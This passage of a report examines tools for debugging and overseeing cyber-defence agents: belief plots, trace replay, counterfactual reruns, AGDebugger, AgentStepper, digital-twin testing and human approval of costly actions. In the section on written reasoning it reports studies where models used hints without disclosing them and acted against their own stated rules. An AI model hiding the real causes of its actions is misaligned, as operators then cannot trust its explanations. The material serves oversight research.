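The belief formula suggests one possible reading, which is not the authors' own. Suppose the traffic is uninformative, so that r = 1 at every step. The belief then depends only on elapsed time and equals 1 − 0.99ⁿ after n steps. It crosses 0.75 at step 138, after 69 minutes. This is correct under the model, because if an intrusion starts with probability 0.01 at each step, about three quarters of all episodes will contain one by then, and the traffic has provided no evidence against one.

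Real traffic is rarely so uninformative, and slightly reassuring signals can stop the drift. With a constant r of 0.98, the belief levels off just below 0.50, but with r = 0.99 it keeps climbing and eventually crosses any threshold. The danger is therefore greatest when normal traffic and attack traffic look nearly the same, as they did for the more skilled attackers.

At least two other explanations are plausible. A chance burst of client activity is more likely over a long wait, and the agent may have reacted to one. Or the neural network may have behaved erratically because its training included few long quiet periods. If p was also 0.01 in training, only a quarter of simulated episodes would have reached step 138 without an intrusion.

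The debugger could help to separate these explanations:

| What the operator sees before the false alarm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The belief rises smoothly while the counts stay ordinary | The model expects an intrusion to have started by now |
| The counts and the belief jump together | A burst of client traffic looked like an attack |
| The belief stays low but the probability of acting rises | The neural network is responding to something else |

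Each one needs a different fix. If the belief drifts upwards, the value of p is worth checking. One intrusion every 50 minutes is convenient for training but far more than most organisations face. On a network with one intrusion a year, p would be about one in a million, and uninformative traffic would take 1.4 years to push the belief past 0.75. The agent would also react more slowly to a real attack, because it would need nine alarming signals in a row instead of four.

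Hammar later tested what happens when the simulator uses the wrong p. The simulator's predicted performance changed noticeably, but the policies trained in it performed almost equally well on the digital twin. This is encouraging, but the twin kept p at 0.01 throughout, so the test does not show how the agent would behave on a network where intrusions are rare.

The demonstration is weak evidence about debuggers. Hammar and Stadler examined their own policies on their own test network, and nobody else tried the tool. They do not report how many episodes they stepped through or how often the false alarm occurred. They show that a person can find a surprising failure this way, but not how many failures the same person would miss.

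### Comparing the agent's picture with the truth

A newer tool, CybORGView, does a similar job for CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges. In *CybORGView*, Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah (2026) describe it as the first visualisation tool, to their knowledge, to give full visibility of a cyber-defence agent's performance beyond the reward. They do not cite Hammar and Stadler's system, which showed beliefs and action probabilities four years earlier.

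CybORGView covers all of training, whereas the 2022 system starts from a finished policy. The user chooses an algorithm, sets the number and length of the episodes, and starts training from a web page. The program stores the rewards, both sides' actions and two versions of the network's state for every time step. Afterwards, the user can plot the reward across episodes, the order of the agent's actions within an episode, and how often it chose each action. With the last plot, the user could quickly spot a policy that had collapsed into repeating a single action.

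Its most useful feature for finding faults is Step Mode, which shows one diagram of each machine's state as the defender agent perceives it and another of the true state. If the attacker controls a server that the agent perceives as clean, the diagrams differ at that server. The user can then go back to the step where the diagrams first differed and see what the attacker had just done. If they repeatedly differ at the same machine, that could indicate a simulator fault like those in CAGE 2.

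CybORGView shows where in the network the agent is wrong. The belief plot in CSLE shows only how uncertain the agent is, because a belief is a single probability for the whole network. However, the data that Tholl and colleagues list for CybORGView do not include action probabilities, so a user could not tell a confident decision from a nearly random one. This is a serious omission for defenders such as KEEP, whose score fell sharply when it always took its most probable action.

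Tholl and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users can examine an agent only after training. The researchers tested the tool only with CybORG, and it supports just two RL algorithms. They designed it for people without RL expertise, so it gives specialists no way to look inside the policy. The paper describes what the screens show but reports no trial with users and no fault that anyone found by using the tool. Its claims about faster debugging and greater confidence are therefore untested.

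### Replaying an episode and changing it

The 2022 demonstration and CybORGView both rely on trace replay, or stepping through a recorded run. The recorded events stay the same even if the agent would now act differently.

With a recording, two people can examine the same episode, and an operator can return to the same moment as often as necessary. If the recording includes the agent's observations, the operator can also load a retrained policy and check how it responds to the same evidence. In the worked intrusion, a new policy might stop at step 3, whereas the old one waited until step 4.

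The recording cannot show whether the earlier response would have helped. Suppose the intruder in the recording logs in with a stolen account at step 4, but the new policy revokes user certificates at step 3. That should block the login, yet the replay still shows it succeeding. After the first changed action, the recorded events might never have happened, so the new policy's responses to them are weak evidence of how well it would work.

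The uses of a recording also depend on what the researchers saved. For their audit of CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues wrote one line per time step, in two formats. For most runs of KEEP, the line contains each agent's raw observation, the action the simulator carried out and the list of machines the attacker held. For H-MARL, it contains the actions, the rewards and the number of compromised machines, but not the observations. Either format is enough to count restores, but only the first would let someone check later how another policy would have reacted.

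The operator needs a counterfactual run to find out whether a different decision would have changed the outcome. This run restarts the episode from a chosen point with something altered. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of failures in language-model agents, describes a procedure for this. The program first recreates the situation before the chosen step by repeating every earlier action, and confirms that each observation matches the original. It then substitutes a different action and has the same agent continue to the end of the task.

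As a control, the program also goes back to the same point, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue. An agent that chooses partly at random may succeed on a second attempt even if nothing has changed, so without this comparison an operator could easily credit the new action with an improvement that was due to luck.

One pair of runs is seldom enough. Suppose stopping at step 3 saves the server in 60 per cent of runs and waiting saves it in 50 per cent. Even after 100 runs of each, the measured difference would have a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the real 10-point advantage could easily go undetected. KEEP would need many repetitions because so much of its score depends on its own random choices.

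Counterfactual runs are straightforward in a simulator. For the gateway problem, the program has to copy little more than the hidden state, the number of stops left and the agent's history. A digital twin is harder to rewind. In Hammar's twin, simulated clients arrive at random and outside connections occasionally lose data, so repeating the same actions would not reproduce the same alerts. The operator would have to save the state of every machine or compare averages over many runs, and a single attack step can take minutes.

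The operator must also decide what to change. Changing a single action is simplest, but it may not avert a failure that had been building for some time. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which deals with an agent that controls pumps, replaces the agent's actions for a set period and then returns control to the trained policy. In *ACTER* (2024), the user defines what counts as a failure, and the program searches for an alternative series of actions, starting some steps earlier, that avoids it. Debuggers for language-model agents can also let users edit an earlier message and rerun the agents from there, as in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025).

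Hammar and Stadler's 2022 paper describes stepping through recorded and simulated episodes, but it does not describe a way to restart an episode partway through with a different action. In principle, this feature would not be difficult to add to the simulated mode, since the simulator can already continue from any state.

Even a well-run counterfactual against a scripted attacker can make an early response look more effective than it would be against a person. The attackers in the 2021 experiments work through a fixed list of commands. If the agent revokes the stolen account at step 3, the script moves on to its next command, but a human intruder might notice the lost access and look for another way in.

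## Debuggers for defenders built on language models

The gateway agent in CSLE turns three counts into a probability for each of two actions, and an operator can plot almost everything that goes into the decision. A defender built on a language model reads and writes text instead. Its trajectory, the record of one run, contains alerts, instructions, the model's reasoning, its commands and their output. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

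The runs also vary, because the model usually picks each token partly at random. The model has no explicit belief for a debugger to plot.

### A planner for incident response

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026) describes an agent that plans how to recover a network after an attack. Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion parameters on 68,000 examples, which pair incident logs with a suitable response or an assessment of progress. About 500 examples came from attacks on CSLE's test network, and larger language models generated the rest.

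In one test incident, a Windows server infected with ransomware is contacting a machine the attacker controls. The reference answer has six steps: cut the server off and block the attacker's address, look for other infected machines, copy the server's disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade the obsolete operating systems, and restore the data from a backup.

The agent tracks its progress with six true-or-false values. They record whether the attack is contained, its scope is known, the evidence is safe, the attacker is out, the system is hardened and services are back. All six start as false. The agent then repeats four steps:

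1. The model writes three candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the model simulates the rest of the recovery three times. It alternates between predicting which values change and writing the next action, until all six are true.
3. The agent picks the candidate with the shortest average simulated recovery.
4. The model predicts the six values after the chosen action.

Without the simulations, the average recovery time rose from 13.5 steps to 20.9, with unnecessary steps counted double. Gemini 2.5, the best of the three larger models compared, took 16.2 steps.

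The output is a written plan, and Hammar and colleagues advise that a person check most actions before anyone carries them out. Other security agents run commands themselves. The incident-analysis agent in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) opens an isolated command line and then alternates between reasoning and running commands. A debugger for such an agent has to record the commands, their output and any changes they make.

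### What to show in place of a belief

The planner's six values are the closest thing it has to a belief, and a debugger could easily display them, but they are predictions based on the original logs and the actions so far. After the agent recommends blocking the attacker's address, "contained" may switch to true even though nobody has checked that the block worked. The planning procedure also has no step that takes in new alerts, which can lower the belief in the gateway problem.

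*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an agent that predicts what kinds of alert will follow an action and compares them with the alerts that arrive. If the two differ greatly, another language model revises the agent's guess about the attacker's tactics. A debugger could show the predicted and actual alerts side by side, so that the operator could check the agent's account against a measurement.

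The comparison is least reliable during normal network activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the alert predictions scored 0.57 for normal activity and between 0.74 and 0.88 for the four most common attack patterns. All six predicted progress values were correct in 98 per cent of test cases. But the test cases came from the same largely machine-written dataset as the training examples, so real incidents may be harder to predict.

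This agent's instructions also allow a progress value to change from false to true but never back. An operator might question this rule, because "contained" would have to stay true even if the attacker returned through a second machine. Anyone who opened the prompt in a debugger could read the rule.

An operator who wanted probabilities could ask the model directly. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tried this with two small open models in a file-management task, where the agent had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model about a file and compared the probabilities it gave to "locked" and "unlocked".

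These answers became less reliable after a switch. Even an accurate table of the locks did not ensure safe actions when the model acted without reasoning first. A curve of such answers would be a poor guide to the agent's next action, even though it would look like the belief plot in CSLE.

### Rewinding a run with AGDebugger

AGDebugger, the tool presented in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, is for teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. Its developers tested it on a team of five, in which one agent plans and the others browse the web, read files, write code and run it. A user works through a failure as follows:

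1. Before any agent processes a message, the tool saves the state of every agent. For the web-browsing agent, this includes the current page and the position on it.
2. The user reads the messages, picks one that looks wrong and edits it.
3. The tool restores the states it saved at that point and puts the edited message back in the queue.
4. The agents carry on from there. The new branch appears in its own column beside the original, so the user can compare them.

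In the ransomware incident, a user might replace "block the attacker's address" with "disconnect the server" and see whether the rest of the plan changes.

The developers aim only for "good enough" saved states, since no tool can restore everything about a remote website or unsend an email. Several of a defender's actions can't be undone either. If the agent has wiped the infected server, rewinding its messages leaves it with a record of an intact disk, although the disk is still wiped. On a digital twin, the operator could avoid this mismatch by restoring the virtual machine as well.

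AGDebugger's user study had 14 participants, all from Microsoft and all experienced with language models. Six looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a reduced version that could not rewind. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both.

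The other eight received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. One task was to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977, and the agents had exchanged 71 messages before getting it wrong. The participants made 24 edits, of which 14 made an instruction more specific. Only two participants got the exact answer. Both had edited messages near the start of the run, which may mean early edits work better, though two people are too few to tell.

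Participants rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5, which is good evidence that people like testing their ideas this way. The study does not show that rewinding helps them find the cause of a failure, and it had no comparison group to test whether rewinding helps them repair one.

### Pausing before a tool call with AgentStepper

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for agents that write and repair software. In each cycle of such an agent, an ordinary program sends a prompt to a language model, runs the tool specified in the reply, and receives the tool's output. AgentStepper can halt the run before and after each model query and each tool call. The last column of the table applies this to a hypothetical defender that carries out its own plan in the ransomware incident.

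| Where the run halts | What the user can edit | Possible use with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model query | The prompt | Remove an alert that may have misled the model |
| After a model query | The model's reply | Replace "wipe the disk" with "copy the disk" |
| Before a tool call | The tool or its inputs | Correct the address that the firewall will block |
| After a tool call | The tool's output | Report that the block failed, to test whether the agent tries again |

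The debugger also saves changes to the files as a new version after every tool call and shows the user which lines differ. Without this record, the user would have to rely on the output of the agent's tools, which can be wrong. In one of the study's tasks, an agent tried to repair a program and received a success message, but a bug had prevented the change from reaching the file.

A defender could fail in the same way if a firewall accepted a command without applying the rule. AgentStepper tracks only files in a folder, so a version for defenders would have to fetch the firewall's actual settings after each command. Connecting AgentStepper to each of three existing software agents took 39 to 42 changed lines of code, but those agents already worked mainly on files.

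Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in the user study. Half used AgentStepper, and the other half read the raw logs in a code editor.

| Task | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 14 questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Find the bug in a program-repair agent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Find the bug in an agent that sets up software projects | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
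| Both bugs together | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The bug-task results exclude one AgentStepper user who already knew the agents. The scores of 64 and 67 per cent are means according to the paper's abstract and medians according to its results section. The difference is small either way, and scores varied widely within both groups. Average frustration fell from 5.4 to 2.4 on a seven-point scale.

Hutter and Pradel report that the improvement in bug finding is statistically significant for both tasks. The counts for each task seem inconsistent with this, since a difference as large as one in six against three in five would often arise by chance (p = 0.24 by Fisher's exact test). The pooled result is stronger but still borderline, because it counts most participants twice.

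Both bugs were in the ordinary code around the model. The second stopped the agent from connecting to the container where it was supposed to work. The study therefore provides little evidence about finding bad decisions by the model, such as isolating the wrong server. The 14 questions were more relevant because they covered a run in which the agent kept repeating the same edit, but the tool made almost no difference on them. Participants also worked from recorded runs, so the results are not evidence about live editing.

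Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a debugger for security agents. The nearest work concerns assistants for security analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who worked as analysts in an operations centre while they built an AI assistant and watched how colleagues used it. It also cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or contained errors. AgentStepper uses a language model to summarise every message in one sentence. Its users can open the full text, but an operator who read only the summaries during an incident could miss an important detail.

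### Why one edited rerun proves little

Some AGDebugger users could not tell whether their edits had any effect. A single successful counterfactual run may be luck, so the operator needs unedited reruns for comparison. AGDebugger allows these because users can restart from a message without changing it.

Suppose a defender agent wipes the infected server before copying its disk, and the operator adds "preserve evidence first" to its instructions. If the agent copies the disk first in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 without the edit, the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.17). If the counts are 24 of 30 and 12 of 30, luck is unlikely to explain it (p < 0.01). *Insights Generator* (2026) describes the same limit for reading trajectories, where a few can suggest a hypothesis but are not enough to validate it at scale.

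This many reruns can take a long time. The agent built by Gao and colleagues needs about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one high-end processor, so 30 runs of each version would take about 20 hours.

Repeating only the next decision is usually quicker. The operator halts the run, asks the model for its next action 20 times from the same text, and carries out none of the replies. If the model chooses to copy the disk 14 times and to wipe it six times, the estimated probability of copying is 70 per cent, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This estimate is the closest equivalent to the action probabilities in CSLE's debugger. Someone has to group replies that describe the same action in different words, and the count doesn't show whether the action would work. The AGDebugger paper suggests repeated runs as a future addition.

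Operators can also turn off random sampling so that the model always picks its most probable token. This makes runs easier to repeat, but the agent being inspected is then not quite the same as the one in use. The CAGE 4 defender KEEP did far worse when researchers restricted it in a similar way.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, build repetition into the agent itself. The model writes N candidate actions and predicts the time T_i that would remain after each one. The agent then calculates a consistency score:

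λ = exp(−(β/N) · Σ(T_i − T̄)²)

T̄ is the average prediction, and β sets how strongly disagreement lowers the score. With β = 0.1 (an invented value), predictions of 4, 4 and 5 steps give a score of 0.98, while 2, 5 and 8 give 0.55. The agent acts only if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it tries out its favoured action in a digital twin or asks an expert, adds the result to the prompt, and generates new candidates.

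The paper defines a hallucinated action as one that does not shorten the expected time to finish the task. It proves that a suitable threshold lets through at most a chosen share of these actions. Limiting the share to 5 per cent requires at least 19 known examples. The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, which may fail when attackers change their methods.

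The score can also miss differences between actions, because it compares only the predicted times. Isolating the web server and isolating the database would count as perfect agreement if the model predicted five remaining steps after each.

Agreement among the candidates also doesn't rule out a mistake that they all share. If each of three candidates independently had a 30 per cent chance of being useless, all three would be useless only 2.7 per cent of the time. In tests of the 2025 planner, extra candidates helped less than they would if errors were independent, and the rate of useless actions fell roughly linearly as candidates were added. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to using only three simulations per candidate. A similar effect would occur if the model misinterpreted misleading logs nearly every time.

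### Whether written reasoning explains the action

Both debuggers display the text that a model writes before it acts, but this text did not necessarily cause the action. Sometimes the order of the text is enough to show that part of it did not. Gao and colleagues, for example, ask their model for an "Action" and an "Explanation". If the model writes them in that order, the explanation cannot have influenced the action, although any reasoning written before both could have.

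Earlier reasoning can also leave out what influenced the decision. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models used a hint to reach an answer but mentioned it in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. A defender might likewise take no action against a server because of a misleading line in a log, but give a different, plausible reason. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) raises the same concern about an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool, citing a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues.

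In other settings the reasoning clearly affects the action. Mouseli and Moayedi gave their agents reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value. The agents acted on this reasoning even when it contradicted their own history. Reasoning before each action also cut the larger model's share of forbidden moves from 15 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent, and the smaller model's from 23 per cent to about 2. Filler text of the same length did not have this effect, so the content mattered. These were small models on a task that was hard to do without step-by-step reasoning, and a defender that needs little reasoning to choose an action may behave differently.

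Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, distinguishes two places where an agent's reasoning and actions can differ. The agents played poker and had to state their decision in a labelled line before making a move. Claude Haiku 4.5's move contradicted its stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases. When a simple program tried to extract the decision from free text instead, the apparent rate was 26 per cent, mostly because the reasoning mentioned several possible moves in passing. A debugger that extracts decisions from free text could report contradictions that don't exist, so it makes sense to require agents to state their decisions in a labelled line.

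However, the model's stated decision often did not follow from its reasoning. In a separate test, the model also had to write down its chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, and its rule for choosing a move. In one hand it put its chance of winning at 42 per cent and the chance it needed at 17 per cent. Its own rule then required a raise, but it only called, on the grounds that the hand was marginal. Of the 653 errors Wang could classify, 218 were decisions that broke the model's own rule, and all but one of these were too cautious. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, such contradictions made up only 8 per cent of the errors.

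An operator can look for the same fault in a defender without knowing the right answer. For example, the agent contradicts itself if it writes that it should isolate any server in contact with the attacker, confirms that a server is in contact, and then decides to keep watching.

Old reasoning left in the prompt can also lead to bad decisions. In the file task, some notes described a file as unlocked, which was correct until a later event locked it. When the smaller model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with the old notes and in 10 without them. With the old notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases. An operator investigating a bad decision should therefore read the latest reasoning and also search the whole prompt for outdated statements, such as "the server is contained".

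The operator can then test a suspected cause by changing it. If the agent gives repeated failed logins as its reason for isolating a server, the operator can halt the run before that decision and ask for the next action 20 times with the failed logins in the prompt and 20 times without them. If the agent isolates the server equally often in both cases, the failed logins were probably not the reason. Editing the agent's reasoning tests more directly whether it affects the action, but this is possible only if the operator can see and replace that reasoning.

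## From the test network to live operation

On a test network, an operator can rewind an attack, look up what the attacker really did, and rerun a decision as often as necessary. Most of this is impossible on a live network, so the operator has to inspect the agent as much as possible before deployment and use different methods afterwards.

### Seven steps to deployment

Hammar sets out seven steps for moving to a live network. CSLE automates much of the work, but a person can check the result of each step before starting the next. The checks in the last column go somewhat beyond those Hammar describes.

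| Step | What happens | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the target system | An engineer lists its machines, services and connections in a configuration file | Whether the file matches the real network |
| 2. Build the digital twin | CSLE creates a virtual copy from the file | Whether the copy runs the same software versions |
| 3. Collect data | Scripted attackers and clients run on the twin while monitors record the results | Whether each attack leaves a trace in the alerts |
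| 4. Identify a model | A program estimates the probabilities that the simulator needs | How many samples support each estimate |
| 5. Learn a policy | The agent trains in the simulator | Simulated episodes, in the strategy debugger |
| 6. Evaluate on the twin | The policy reacts to live measurements, and its actions affect running software | Staged attacks, with the attacker's moves alongside |
| 7. Deploy | The policy starts to act on the real network | Signals, belief and actions, but not the attacker's moves |

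The early checks are easy to skip because they don't involve the agent, but a mistake in step 1 affects every later step. If the configuration file omits an old file server, the twin lacks it too, and the simulator never produces that server's alerts. The policy could then pass every test in step 6 and still misread the real network.

In step 3, the organisation can record alerts from its own ordinary traffic and check whether the twin produces similar counts. It can rarely do the same for attacks, because few organisations have enough recorded intrusions.

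Step 6 gives the fullest view of the agent. In CSLE's documentation, *Emulation System* lists what the twin records at each time step. The record includes the name, commands, outcome and execution time of every action by either side, as well as the alerts, failed logins and number of active clients. A live network can supply everything on this list except the attacker's actions.

### How well the policies worked on the twin

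Hammar's 2026 evaluation covers four tasks. Flow control is the gateway problem from earlier sections. In recovery control, the agent decides when to restore copies of a web server that an attacker may have compromised. In replication control, it decides how many copies to run. In segmentation control, it defends a 64-machine network by moving machines between zones, changing access rights or shutting machines down.

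Hammar trained policies for six problems, three with attackers that follow a fixed strategy and three, including segmentation, with attackers that adapt to the defender. Flow control and replication control appear in both groups. The results are averages over five random seeds, the starting values for the random numbers in training and testing.

The policies did slightly worse on the twin than in the simulator, though the two sets of curves in Hammar's charts are close together. The learned policies clearly outperformed two fixed rules: the 75 per cent belief threshold described earlier, and one that restores a machine after any alert of medium priority or higher.

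The small gap is good evidence that the simulator captured what mattered on the twin. It is much weaker evidence about a real network, because Hammar fitted the simulator to measurements from the twin. The twin's attackers choose from a fixed list of actions and exploit catalogued software flaws dating from 2010 to 2017. The twin's clients arrive according to a formula. If real employees and attackers behave differently, the simulator could match the twin while both misrepresent a real network.

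The conference abstract for Hammar's paper calls the test conditions "semi-operational". Hammar has not tested the policies in production and says that further study is needed to find out whether they would do as well there.

### How much a modelling error could matter

Hammar also proves a limit on how far the simulator's prediction can be from the real result. Let f be the real transition probabilities and f̃ the simulator's. Suppose that, for every state and every pair of attacker and defender actions, the differences |f − f̃| add up to at most α across all possible next states. Then, for any fixed pair of attacker and defender policies:

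|real value − simulated value| ≤ αγβ / (1 − γ)²

The value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, γ is the discount factor, and β is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step.

No value can exceed β/(1 − γ), so wrong probabilities at a single step can shift the prediction by at most αγβ/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, and adding up the discounted repetitions divides this bound by 1 − γ again, which gives the formula.

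With α = 0.01, β = 1 and Hammar's discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 99. All values in this example lie between −100 and 100. If the simulator predicted 50, the real value could be anywhere from −49 to 100, so the guarantee is nearly useless.

An α of 0.01 does not require a gross mistake. It would result in the gateway problem if intrusions began with a probability of 0.015 per step instead of 0.01. α would have to be about 0.0001 to bring the limit down to 1. Estimating the start probability that precisely would take about four million steps, or nearly four years at 30 seconds per step, even if someone could label every intrusion correctly.

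The condition also covers only the transition probabilities, not z, the link between the hidden state and the alert counts. That link may well differ more between the twin and a real network than the transition probabilities do.

The formula describes the worst case, and Hammar's measurements are more encouraging. Training with the wrong start probability noticeably changed the performance that the simulator predicted, but had little effect on how the policies did on the twin.

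Training with a slightly wrong start probability could produce almost the right policy but a very inaccurate forecast of its score. Suppose a defender never acts and receives a reward of +1 for each clean step and −1 for each step under intrusion. Its expected value is 0.5 if the start probability is 0.01 and −19.5 if it is 0.015, a difference of 20 points for identical behaviour. Operators therefore have reason to be wary of using the simulated score to predict live performance. Hammar's test varied one parameter in one task, so other errors could do more damage to the policy.

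### Moving a policy to another network

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is how much the simulated machines, users and attackers differ from the real ones, and a perfect digital twin would close it. The modelling gap would remain, because it comes from the way designers turn a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards.

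The modelling gap includes what the workshop participants called "magic" observations. In some simulators, the agent's input directly includes whether a machine is compromised, which no real sensor can detect reliably. A debugger would display this input like any other, so the operator should ask which sensor will supply each input on the live network.

Differences in timing also cause problems. Many simulators make the attacker and defender take turns in steps of equal length, whereas real actions overlap and can take from seconds to minutes. Simulated episodes also end after a set period, but a real intruder may enter a network months before doing any damage.

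Researchers have mostly studied transfer between simulators. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved attack agents to new simulators without retraining them. Their software translates the new simulator's observations into a format the agent's policy can use, and the policy's choices into commands the simulator accepts. One policy won 99 per cent of episodes in its original simulator, CyberWheel, and 47 per cent in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator.

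In CyberBattleSim, which is less like the original simulator, the policy did almost nothing and won no episodes even with the format matched, because the same position in its input now meant something different. When the researchers added a neural network that makes observations from the two simulators statistically alike, the transferred policy won all 20 test episodes.

This failure would be hard to spot, since an agent that never acts because its inputs are scrambled looks much like a working agent on a quiet network. The operator could tell the two apart by staging a harmless attack and checking whether the agent's probability of acting rises.

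Saika and colleagues also made a limited comparison with emulated machines. They measured how much each policy's mix of actions differed from that of a policy evaluated directly on the emulator, with 0 meaning identical. The transferred policies scored about 0.09 and the original 0.11. This is weak evidence of transfer, since two agents can use the same mix of actions at different moments. The researchers left full emulation tests to future work and did not use a live network.

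Nyberg and colleagues offer more direct evidence about defenders because they moved simulator-trained agents to a virtual network. They trained one agent on perfect observations and another on observations with 1 per cent of attack signals falsely added or missed. In the payroll attack described earlier, the second agent received about 5,800 penalty points, less than half the first agent's total but still twice the total from doing nothing.

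The noise-trained agent did better against an attacker that explored the network more widely. It totalled about 8,600 points, compared with 10,900 for doing nothing, although the two human operators who faced this attacker averaged 2,900.

Their appendix describes several faults that had nothing to do with the policy:

- The first version of the command for isolating a machine also stopped that machine from sending alerts, so the agent lost sight of anything happening on it.
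- Some commands never ran, for instance because a queue was full, but the software assumed they had succeeded.
- Simulated employees switched machines back on after the agent had shut them down.
- The attack software malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the problem only when they ran an agent that did nothing.

Someone watching a screen that showed only the agent's inputs and action probabilities could easily miss all four faults. The screen should also show whether each command took effect and whether each sensor is still reporting. To guard against the last fault, the researchers began each day by running the attacker without a defender.

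### Watching the agent on a live network

A live display can show the same signals, belief and action probabilities that the debugger shows on the twin. It should need only modest extra computing power. In Hammar's tests, the monitoring programs added around 6 per cent to processor use and 1 per cent to memory use.

The main loss in live operation is the half of the screen that shows the attacker. If the belief jumps to 90 per cent, the operator can see which counts caused the jump, but not whether an intruder is present. An investigation may settle the question days later. Intrusions that nobody discovers never enter the statistics, so live records reveal false alarms better than missed attacks.

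An absence of alerts is also ambiguous. Suppose the belief in the gateway problem is at 94 per cent when the alert feed fails, and the software records zeros instead of missing data. If zeros are half as likely during an intrusion as in normal traffic, the belief falls to 35 per cent within five steps, or two and a half minutes. On screen, the danger would appear to be passing, when the agent had lost its sensor.

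The operator cannot pause the attacker either. Halting an episode in the debugger freezes both sides, but stopping a live agent leaves the intruder free to continue. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), the CSET and Turing Institute study mentioned earlier, includes the ability to redirect or terminate an agent among its requirements for a trustworthy system. An organisation that provides a stop button also needs to decide who takes over the defence and what happens to the machines the agent has already isolated.

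### Running the agent in advisory mode

An organisation can first run the agent in advisory mode, where it receives live data and recommends actions but cannot carry them out. Operators can compare its recommendations with their own decisions, and a bad recommendation does no harm unless somebody follows it.

Such a trial is a good way to measure false alarms. If the agent made no needless recommendations in 30 days, the operator could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one every ten days, provided traffic during the trial was typical. One false alarm every ten days might still be too many for a tool that can shut a gateway, so a longer trial could be necessary.

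A month with no detected attacks provides almost no evidence about whether the agent missed any. The organisation can stage its own attacks and have testers record every move, which restores the inspection tool's view of the attacker's actions for a few hours. This tests the agent on real sensors and real background traffic, but only against the methods the testers chose.

Advisory mode has the same weakness as trace replay, because the agent's actions do not affect what happens next. If it recommends isolating a server and the operator declines, the alerts continue and the agent may repeat its advice every 30 seconds. Counting each repetition as a separate mistake would make the agent look much worse than it is.

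Some faults cannot appear in advisory mode. The isolation command that cut off its own alerts would have looked harmless, because nobody would have run it. Operators need to test each command on the twin, and then preferably on an unimportant live machine, before they let the agent use it.

### Human approval for costly actions

After the advisory trial, the organisation can let the agent carry out some actions alone and require approval for others. Each approval request acts as a breakpoint on the live network, letting the operator inspect the evidence before the action takes effect. For a defender built on a language model, the request would fit naturally where AgentStepper halts the agent, before each tool call.

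Official guidance favours this kind of division. In May 2026, CISA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies recommend continuous monitoring and want people to keep approving high-impact actions. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that organisations should start with lower-risk tasks and expand gradually.

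The US standards institute, NIST, has also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile that covers the use of AI in cyber defence. According to National Law Review's summary, the draft includes naming a human owner for an AI system's actions and defining who approves AI-assisted defence actions.

Lohn and colleagues suggest matching an agent's autonomy to the complexity of the action and the impact of a mistake. They also point out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step. Commercial practice, as far as vendors describe it, is similar. Blackpoint's agent acts alone when its confidence is high, and most security professionals in Darktrace's survey said their AI needed human approval.

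A rough calculation shows when approval is worth the delay. Let x be the odds of an intrusion, k the number of minutes that approval takes, D the damage an intruder does per minute, and F the cost of a needless action. If the operator always decides correctly, asking is worthwhile when:

F / D > k · x

The left side is the harm done by a needless action, measured in minutes of intrusion damage. With a five-minute wait and a belief of 75 per cent (odds of 3), the agent should ask before acting when a needless action would do more harm than 15 minutes of intrusion. At 94 per cent (odds of about 16), the threshold rises to about 80 minutes. An agent might therefore revoke one employee's certificate on its own authority but ask before blocking every customer.

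The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, which is not true of every attack. Lohn and colleagues describe HermeticWiper, a program that disabled computers in Ukraine by deleting software they needed to start up. Analysts identified it within hours, but too late for victims whose machines it had already wiped. People can still intervene in many attacks, because large file transfers take time and some attackers move slowly to avoid detection. The agent could also take a reversible step that causes little disruption, such as isolating one machine, while it waits for permission to do more.

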